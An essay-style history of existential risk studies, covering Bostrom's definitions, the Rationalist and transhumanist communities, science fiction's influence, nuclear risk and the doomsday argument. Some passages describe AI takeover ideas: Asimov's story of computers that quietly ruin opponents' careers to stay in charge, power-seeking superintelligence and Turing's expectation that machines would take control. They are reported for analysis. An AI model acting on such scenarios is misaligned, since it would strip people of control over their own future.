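# How the Rationalist Community and AI Research Came Together in Existential Risk Studies

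## What is existential risk studies, and who is said to have made it?

Existential risk studies is the academic study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial intelligence, as well as stranger possibilities, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Its best-known research groups have been small university institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. The field's name is unsettled. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a short history of the field, lists "Existential Risk Research" and "Existential Risk Mitigation" as alternatives.

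Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, credits the same paper with introducing the term. There is less agreement about who else deserves credit. In one account, AI researchers and the Rationalist community, an internet movement devoted to clearer thinking, converged to create the field.

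### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers by how many people they reach (personal, local or global) and how badly they affect each one (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom also gives examples of the other five combinations. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity can live through it.

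Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. He counts a life sentence or permanent severe brain injury as terminal for a single person, because the victim survives but loses the kind of life he or she hoped for. He applies the same idea to the whole species, defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

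If a totalitarian government ruled the whole world but collapsed after ten years, humanity would have suffered an endurable catastrophe, however many people died. Bostrom's own example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. If surveillance technology made the same regime impossible to overthrow, so that it lasted as long as there were people to rule, the catastrophe would be existential even without extinction, because every later generation would have lost the chance of anything better. The Black Death was endurable because Europe recovered, despite losing a large part of its population. Bostrom calls even the worst disasters of this kind "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of the species (hence Beard and Torres's title). He also says that being endurable does not make a risk acceptable.

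The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "potential". In 2002 Bostrom took it to mean, fairly specifically, the potential to develop into "posthumanity", a condition in which people or their successors have abilities far beyond ours. One of his examples of an existential risk is a stable world government that halts technological progress, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. Many readers would call that world a disaster because it lacks freedom, but Bostrom includes it because it prevents posthumanity. People can therefore agree that a future is an existential catastrophe but disagree about why. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that the most popular definitions still rest on "techno-utopian" assumptions like Bostrom's.

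Bostrom also defines "risk" broadly. A danger counts if it has some probability given the best knowledge of the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. On this reading, researchers can study a catastrophe without first showing that it is possible, as long as nobody can yet rule it out. That seems to me unavoidable for events without precedent, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever estimates the risk.

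Many people use the term more narrowly. Torres observed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that writers more often use it to mean only human extinction. Torres cited the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which at the time described an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire species. American law also uses the narrow sense. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report written in response to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, equate existential risk with human extinction. That definition would exclude a permanent tyranny, whereas the Alignment Forum's entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as one of its two examples. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's broad definition perhaps the most canonical.

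A **global catastrophic risk** is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) could draw on past examples in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, since wars and plagues have caused death and destruction on that scale more than once. Humanity has never experienced an existential catastrophe, which is one reason global catastrophic risks, the broader category, are easier to study.

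Extinction by plague or nuclear war can be described as simply the worst kind of global catastrophic risk. That description works less well for the outcomes that only Bostrom's definition includes. In one of them, the technical obstacles to posthumanity prove too great and humanity stays as it is, with people perhaps living about as well as they do now. Whether anyone has suffered "serious harm" in that case depends on how much one thinks they were owed.

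### The groups in the story

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, for instance by slowing ageing or enhancing intelligence. Beard and Torres trace its themes back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, but a community of transhumanists formed only in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. The community included the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning group with a busy mailing list.

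The Rationalist community grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009). Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and the psychology of cognitive bias, and many of them regard advanced AI as the greatest danger humanity faces. They have no particular connection with Descartes or philosophical rationalism.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers give to global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk. Those who prioritize existential risk are often longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, chiefly because so many people may live in it. In a strong form of this view, the value of the very long-term future overwhelms other moral considerations. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, associates that form with Oxford's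 Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and some effective altruists.

"AI researchers" is the loosest of the labels. It covers university computer scientists and engineers at companies, but also people outside both who worked on what is now called AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Beard and Torres introduce Eliezer Yudkowsky as an AI researcher, but he also created LessWrong and wrote much of what the Rationalist community read. An account of Rationalists meeting AI researchers can therefore count him in both groups.

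Scientists warned of nuclear war long before any of these groups existed. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Beard and Torres place this work in the field's "prehistory", partly because it tended to address one threat at a time, whereas Bostrom treated the threats together.

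### Dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The mathematician I. J. Good argues that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", a rapid chain of improvement. |
| 1983 | The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues publish a study of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. |
| 1993 | The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge publishes an essay on the coming Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. |
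| 1996 | The philosopher John Leslie publishes *The End of the World*, a book on human extinction. |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks". |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford. |
| 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky begin writing on Overcoming Bias. |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong. |
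| 2011 | Organisers in Oxford adopt the name "effective altruism". |
| 2012 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helps to found CSER at Cambridge. |
| 2014 | Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute in the United States; Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*. |
| 2024 | Oxford closes FHI. |

The entry for 2000 differs from Beard and Torres, who give 2005 as the year Yudkowsky founded his institute. Their date can't be right, because Bostrom's 2002 paper cites a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, "Friendly AI", with an address on the Singularity Institute's own website. The difference matters because the later date makes an organisation devoted to AI risk look like a contemporary of FHI, when it existed before the field's founding paper.

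### The claim, and the trouble with its dates

Existential risk studies had a definition, a research programme and an institute at Oxford before the Rationalist community had anywhere to meet under its own name, so Rationalists and AI researchers can't have converged to create the field, as is claimed. Bostrom's paper, which Beard and Torres treat as the start of the field, came out in March 2002, when he was at Yale. Overcoming Bias started four years later, and LessWrong seven years later. FHI, the first university institute for the subject, opened a year before Overcoming Bias.

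Beard and Torres also don't treat the Rationalists as a separate stage in the field's development. They describe three "waves" of ideas. The first rested on transhumanism and a utilitarian concern with creating as much well-being as possible, and the second on effective altruism and longtermism. The third came out of contact with other subjects, such as disaster studies and environmental science. Yudkowsky appears in the first wave as a "singularitarian", someone who thinks the Singularity would be good and wants to help bring it about. I wouldn't put too much weight on this, because Beard and Torres say that their waves are not cohesive social groups, and a history of ideas can easily miss who was talking to whom. Other historians divide the credit differently.

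Before the Rationalist community had a name, several of the people who later built it were already in contact with Bostrom through the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and early 2000s. Some of these connections appear in his 2002 paper, where he thanks Hanson, later of Overcoming Bias, and Brian Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's two backers at the Singularity Institute. He also refers readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis of how a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) might destroy us through badly chosen goals. Bostrom had presented an earlier version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology.

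The same acknowledgments also name John Leslie, whose book on extinction had come out six years earlier, and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. Being thanked in a paper is weak evidence of influence, since it shows contact but reveals little about who got which idea from whom.

Even if the contacts mattered a great deal, the reply changes the claim about who made the field. There was no Rationalist community in 2001, and many of these people were meeting as transhumanists. If those exchanges produced the field, transhumanism deserves more of the credit than Rationalism, since the participants who became Rationalists did so later.

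## What did science fiction contribute?

Yudkowsky and other transhumanists came to their ideas partly through science fiction. Its authors had imagined the end of humanity since the early 19th century, and they also imagined machines that displace people. Their influence on existential risk studies is easiest to trace in the essays and commentary they published alongside their stories. Yudkowsky later wrote a novel that introduced new readers to Rationalist ideas.

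### Extinction by natural causes

In 1805 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published *The Last Man*, a novel in which humanity dwindles through infertility. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes an Earth without light or life. Beard and Torres think the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora probably inspired it. In 1826 Byron's friend Mary Shelley published her own novel called *The Last Man*, whose narrator watches a plague and other disasters kill everyone else in the late 21st century.

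The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists formulated in the early 1850s, gave novelists a new way to imagine the world ending. H. G. Wells's time traveller (1895) goes 30 million years into the future and finds a cold, dark and almost lifeless planet. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and a succession of human species, the second of which descends from 35 survivors of the first. *Homo sapiens* dies out early in the book. This need not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Stapledon therefore distinguished the fate of our species from the fate of its descendants seventy years before Bostrom did, though Bostrom may not have got the idea from him.

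Novelists were only partly ahead of scientists in thinking about human extinction. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of a historian's work, dates the first serious thinking about the subject to the early 1700s. In 1870, twenty-five years before Wells's novel, the American geologist Alexander Winchell described the last man gazing on a frozen Earth. Writers often took the cause of extinction from science and imagined what it would be like to be there.

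Writers also thought about remedies for catastrophes. Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In Alfred Walter Stewart's *Nordenholt's Million* (1923), a plutocrat builds a refuge in Scotland after engineered bacteria destroy the food supply.

Beard and Bronson (2023) suggest in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that novelists were perhaps the first group to fully express the idea that humanity could die out, but they credit the subject's "true foundation" to scientists and philosophers from the 1940s onward. They cite Wells as a novelist who directly influenced academic research, through his non-fiction book *Anticipations* (1901), a founding text of futures studies. They also credit Isaac Asimov, a biochemist as well as a novelist, with the first book-length survey of the full range of possible existential catastrophes,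 *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). Asimov's survey weakens any claim that Bostrom was the first to treat the threats together, although no research field grew up around it.

### Machines that replace their makers

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, with people breeding them, and he urged his readers to destroy every machine. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought we might be better off domesticated. Beard and Bronson call the essay the first mention of human extinction through self-improving machines, though Butler predicted domestication rather than extinction. Permanent domestication would still count as existential on Bostrom's definition.

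Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", depicts human extinction. Its robots are artificial workers made of a flesh-like material. Humans grow idle and stop having children. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robot revolts, so in the 1940s he gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov got his plots by finding ways for these plausible-sounding laws to go wrong.

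In "Runaround" (1942), a robot endangers two engineers on Mercury even though no one built it to be malicious and every law works as its designers intended. The engineers send the robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the second law has only a weak effect, and the robot's makers have strengthened its third law because it was expensive. There is danger near the pool, so the robot approaches until self-preservation balances obedience, then runs in circles at that distance while the engineers' protection against the heat fails. One of them finally walks into danger so that the first law will override the other two.

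"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) applies the same idea to the whole planet. Computers that manage the world economy conclude that they can best protect humanity by staying in charge, and they quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them. Humanity is comfortable but no longer decides its own future.

Present-day fears about AI have more in common with Asimov's plots than with Čapek's. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) describes a prominent scenario in existential risk studies as collateral damage, in which a powerful program pursues a goal without regard for people and can do harm without any desire for power. Asimov had dramatized a version of that problem by 1942. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who thinks for long about giving orders to a literal-minded servant is likely to run into the same problem.

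### What people in the field read

Yudkowsky gives the clearest first-hand account of a book changing someone's life. He borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library, a collection by Vernor Vinge, who wrote fiction and taught computer science. On page 47 he found Vinge's description of the Singularity. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls thinking first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In another post that December, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was sixteen at the time.

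The passage that set Yudkowsky's course was an argument, although it appeared in a book of stories. *Re: What Is the Singularity?*, another mailing-list post, quotes more of it, and Vinge is clearly writing about his own work. He had tried to extrapolate from existing technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) quotes him calling this "a problem writers face" whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people in other creative work would meet the same difficulty.

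Science fiction did not at first lead Yudkowsky to work on preventing extinction. In his 1998 post he wanted to bring the Singularity about, although he no longer felt sure that superintelligent machines would leave us alive. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater", and wrote that his commitment hardly depended on the odds. An earlier book had pushed him the same way. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine. In it, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle defended technology against people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. Yudkowsky's reading helps to explain why he cared about superintelligence, but not why he later came to fear it.

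The transhumanist Max More, a founder of the Extropians, also read Vinge. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More says he read *True Names* in 1987 and three of Vinge's other books by 1993. He enjoyed their libertarian settings and was fascinated by the long stretch of time in *Marooned in Realtime*. More knew the books early, but he may have liked them because he already held such views.

Vinge also influenced the Rationalists' vocabulary. A commenter in *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term Technological Singularity*, a LessWrong discussion after his death in 2024, calls him a major influence on the site's whole culture and gives the example of "godshatter", a word from his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Yudkowsky borrowed the word in 2007 for an essay on why people want so many different things.

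The evidence is thinner for the rest of the field. Beard and Torres write that early exposure to speculative fiction has "undoubtedly" influenced many scholars of existential risk, but they name none. Grba makes a similar claim about several generations of scientists and engineers, citing Arthur C. Clarke, Asimov and Ursula K. Le Guin among their inspirations. Both claims are plausible, but Yudkowsky's testimony doesn't show that science fiction influenced Bostrom, Tallinn or Martin Rees, the astronomer who founded CSER with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price.

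I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, brought ideas from research to film. He published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and he advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out in 1968. HAL, the film's computer, kills all but one of the crew of its spaceship. When he advised Kubrick, Good already had a worry similar to the fear of AI that some people trace back to HAL.

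### A novel that brought in readers

In *Re: Book: Brainchild*, Yudkowsky (1997) asked for a book on how to write science fiction because he might want to write some and worried about "being enthralled by my ideas". The result was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in chapters between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry has had a scientific education and investigates magic by experiment.

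Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that he writes fiction because it conveys experience, while non-fiction conveys knowledge (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). He said he could use diagrams to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but had to write a character who reasons that way to make readers feel what it is like.

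The novel had an audience on LessWrong, where readers had reached chapter 82 and their fourteenth discussion thread by April 2012. A biography of Yudkowsky pasted into a comment on *You appear to be winning this round, so what's the problem?* lists favourable reviews by the novelist David Brin, the programmer Aaron Swartz and Robin Hanson, among others. Hanson had already blogged with Yudkowsky, so he was not a newcomer drawn in by the novel.

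The novel came too late to help create the field, however many people it recruited, because its first chapters appeared eight years after Bostrom's paper. It could bring people to a community that already existed, but a reader who found LessWrong through it was still some way from doing research on risk.

### Why the field distrusts stories

Some of the people who read and wrote science fiction also warned against reasoning from it. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a **good-story bias**. If our sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, we will overrate the futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

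In a hypothetical example, a woman has seen dozens of films about robot wars and none about sudden extinction. She puts the chance that people will fight off a robot army at 10 per cent, and the chance that everyone will die without warning at 1 per cent. She then decides that her viewing explains part of the gap, and corrects the figures to 6 and 5 per cent. Humanity survives the robot war, so only the second figure is an estimate of extinction, and it has risen fivefold although she has learned nothing new about robots. Bostrom can therefore say that allowing for the bias may raise the probability of existential risks as a group.

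However, the argument depends on the supposition that films have shaped people's estimates. Bostrom gives no evidence for this, and he calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

Yudkowsky complains that people treat stories as evidence. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he writes that more than half the time he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People use the films as if they were historical cases, even though nobody thinks they are true. They ask whether AI led to nuclear war, as though it had happened on some other planet.

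A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium Space Sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for outcomes too minor to list. A whole book like that would be unreadable. Every detail that makes a story readable is another claim about the future, and the author has usually chosen it for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

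He also makes the point using bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. In his example, a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, so the odds against it begin at about 2¹⁰⁰ to one, a 31-digit number. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds against fall to four to one, and the idea is worth discussing. Another ten bits would make it 256 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to pick out one possibility, from an enormous number, as worth discussing, and someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that step.

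Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was arguing about what had happened to a fictional character.

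Not everyone took these warnings at face value. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog critical of Singularitarians, repeats a reader's complaint that dismissing all science fiction as irrational was their "latest gambit". That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who objected to using stories as evidence and later wrote a very long story himself. But the warnings are still somewhat convenient. A superintelligence that kills everyone in an instant makes a poor film, so both men's corrections make the scenario that Yudkowsky takes most seriously look more credible, even though many false ideas would make poor films too.

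### The charge that the field is science fiction

Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, says that Bostrom's work is "replete with science-fictional tropes" and has set the tone for existential risk studies. He argues that science fiction makes some ideas attractive whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the worst effect of other people's imaginations is that we stop using our own. Grba also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence such speculations "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and can't support policy.

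Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This part of his case doesn't address Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that a machine might seek power as a means to almost any goal. Grba's objection fits the plot of *R.U.R.*, but Bostrom's argument is closer to "The Evitable Conflict".

Horgan put a blunter version to Yudkowsky, calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts by psychoanalysing people. Suppose an AI improves itself, and this lets it find a further improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays at one half, the gains shrink, and their total never exceeds twice the first one. If *k* stays above one, each gain is larger than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion.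 The outcome depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapist in either case, so their escapism is very weak evidence about *k*.

This reply seems right but incomplete. An idea can come from a novel and be true. But the reply is in tension with what Yudkowsky says about *The Matrix*. If most of the work is finding which possibilities deserve attention, it matters how people came to discuss this one. A scenario doesn't deserve attention just because it made a good film. The field's best answer is that Good reached the intelligence explosion by argument, and that Vinge's commentary on page 47 was also an argument.

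Mitchell's objection still stands, because it concerns evidence and doesn't depend on science fiction. Yudkowsky responded to such doubts by looking for indirect evidence. He told Horgan that if human intelligence were close to a ceiling, investment in computer chess should have brought diminishing returns once programs passed the human level, and it did not. Chess is a good counterexample to the idea that machines must stall at our level, but it is much weaker evidence about *k*, because programmers, rather than the programs themselves, made the improvements.

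## Who warned of extinction before the field existed?

Physicists, philosophers and computer scientists all wrote about the end of humanity before Bostrom's 2002 paper. Physicists had to calculate whether one of their own tests might kill everyone. Philosophers asked how bad extinction would be and how likely it is, and several founders of computer science warned that machines might take control.

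### Physicists and the bomb

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air. Very hot nuclei move fast enough to fuse when they collide, and fusion releases more heat. If that heat made the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction could keep going and spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, took the danger seriously at one point, but his colleagues soon found strong reasons to dismiss it. Before the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico.

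Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared the rate at which collisions between nitrogen nuclei, the most dangerous reaction available in air, would produce energy against the rate at which fast-moving electrons would radiate it away. Air is transparent to that radiation, so it would escape. The reaction could spread only if, at some temperature, the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for instance, that the energy from each reaction would stay where the reaction took place.

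The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of only about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. To start a reaction that could sustain itself, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to roughly that temperature, which was far beyond any weapon then being considered. In a ball that large, radiation would also carry off more energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

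Beard and Bronson correctly write that scientists quickly dismissed the worry, but LA-602 came a year after the first test. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory finally ruled the reaction out under any circumstances. They found that the oceans would burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

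People still use the episode as a warning. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said he feared that competition with China would lead to excessive risks with AI, much as the Manhattan Project's physicists had gone ahead despite thinking they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere. A LessWrong post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, discusses the comparison. The physicists had worried mainly about nitrogen, and they had good arguments that the test was safe before they ran it. They seem to have been more careful than Zhao suggests, although nobody outside the project could check their work.

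By the 1950s scientists were more afraid of war than of an accident. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes mutations, signed the 1955 manifesto with Russell and Einstein. The signatories feared that radioactive particles from hydrogen bombs would spread far beyond the targets, so that a minority would die suddenly and everyone else slowly. They admitted that no one knew how far the particles would travel, and said only that a war with these bombs "might possibly" end the human race.

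In 1957 Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, followed the manifesto with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with vital background work for the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They also say that Pugwash still has the widest global reach of any existential risk organisation. A group that most people would consider an arms control organisation has therefore done as much, and probably more, about existential risk as the institutes that later adopted the term.

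In December 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues described a new danger from nuclear war. They calculated that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out of the air, and would block sunlight for months. After a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of the continents would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. An attack of only 100 megatons could have similar effects if it fell on cities, because cities contain so much fuel. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

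Sagan's group had used a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere, which left out the heat that oceans supply to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included it, and found much milder cooling. They judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely. Later researchers have worried more about famine. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by starvation, though even that war would leave many survivors.

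Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* was published in 2003, a year after Bostrom's paper, but it belongs to the same tradition of scientists alarmed by science. Beard and Bronson quote his observation that nature caused the worst disasters for most of history, whereas people caused the greatest catastrophes of the 20th century. Rees, who later co-founded CSER, gave our present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the 21st century. This was a personal judgement about civilisation, not an estimate of the chance of extinction, although readers often take it for one.

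Forecasts like this are hard to check. Rees also bet that by 2020 an act of bioterrorism or a biological error would have killed a million people. Covid-19 had killed more than a million by then, but scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. Even probabilities for the past are uncertain. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate of a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, and add that we may never know the real chances.

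### How bad would extinction be?

Sagan also tried to estimate how much worse extinction would be than a war with survivors. Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, he supposed that humanity might last ten million years, roughly as long as a successful species does, with a constant population and lifetimes of about a century. About 500 trillion more people would then be born, a million times as many as would die in a war that killed 500 million.

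The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a more careful version of the comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

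The world had nearly 4.8 billion people in 1984. A war that killed 99 per cent of them would cause about 4.75 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add only 48 million. Anyone who counts only deaths will therefore agree with the majority that the difference between peace and such a war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit also considered what the survivors might go on to do. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history might still lie ahead if those 48 million people lived.

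Parfit gave two reasons for caring about human extinction. A utilitarian will care about all the happiness future people could have. Other people may care more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which could go much further than they have so far. He thought that ethics without religion was a particularly young subject, and that nobody could yet say how far it would get.

Many philosophers reject the utilitarian reason. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should be in favour of making existing people happy but neutral about creating more happy people. On his view, people who never exist lose nothing, so killing everyone is worse than killing 99 per cent mainly because another 48 million people die. Someone who agrees with Narveson can still regret the end of science and art, but it is hard to say how much that loss should weigh against billions of deaths.

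Parfit's comparison also depends on the survivors recovering. If 48 million people could never rebuild civilisation, the two wars would be much closer in value, and both would be existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. As he had guessed, most respondents saw the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. When the researchers told people that the survivors would go on to build a far better world, most agreed with Parfit. Many people who disagree with him seem to do so because they aren't thinking about the distant future or don't expect it to be good.

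### The doomsday argument

In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie asked how likely extinction is and defended the **doomsday argument**, which the physicist Brandon Carter had proposed in the early 1980s. The argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many people will ever live.

Suppose a man draws a ticket from one of two boxes without knowing which. One box has tickets numbered 1 to 10, and the other 1 to 5,000. He draws number 7. The chance of drawing that number is 1 in 10 from the small box and 1 in 5,000 from the large one, so it is 500 times more likely from the small box. Leslie thought we should reason the same way about our birth ranks.

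About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that the number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion. With the smaller total, the last birth would be less than 800 years away at the present rate. Someone who knows nothing about her birth rank might give the smaller total a probability of only 1 per cent. She then learns that she is roughly the 100-billionth person. If she could equally well have been anyone who ever lives, her chance of having that exact rank was 1 in 200 billion with the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion with the larger. Her rank is 500 times likelier with the smaller total, so she multiplies the odds of that total by 500.

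| | 200 billion people ever | 100 trillion people ever |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before considering birth rank | 1% | 99% |
| Weight after considering birth rank | 1 × 500 = 500 | 99 × 1 = 99 |
| Resulting probability | 500/599, about 83% | 99/599, about 17% |
| Weight if one's existence also counts as evidence | 500 × 1 = 500 | 99 × 500 = 49,500 |
| Resulting probability | 1% | 99% |

The last two rows show the main objection, which the Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks raised in 1992. The woman in the example might never have been born. If 100 trillion people will live, there are 500 times as many chances for her to be one of them, so her existence is evidence for the larger total. Bostrom later called this the **self-indication assumption**: a person should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. This multiplies the larger total's weight by 500, which exactly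 cancels the effect of her birth rank and returns her estimate to 1 per cent.

The self-indication assumption also has an odd consequence. If two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, anyone who accepts the assumption should be almost certain, before any experiment, that the theory with more observers is true. Bostrom rejects the assumption for this reason, while other philosophers accept the consequence. Philosophers have not settled this disagreement or whether the doomsday argument works.

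It is also unclear who counts as a person in the calculation. If our descendants change so much that they no longer belong in the same group as us, a small number of human births might mean that humanity has turned into something else. And the argument doesn't identify what might kill us. Leslie first estimated the risk by looking at actual dangers, then used the argument to raise his estimates. He put the chance of extinction over the next five centuries at about 30 per cent.

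### Turing and Wiener on control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, presented on a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) discussed machines that could learn from experience. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which had described this.

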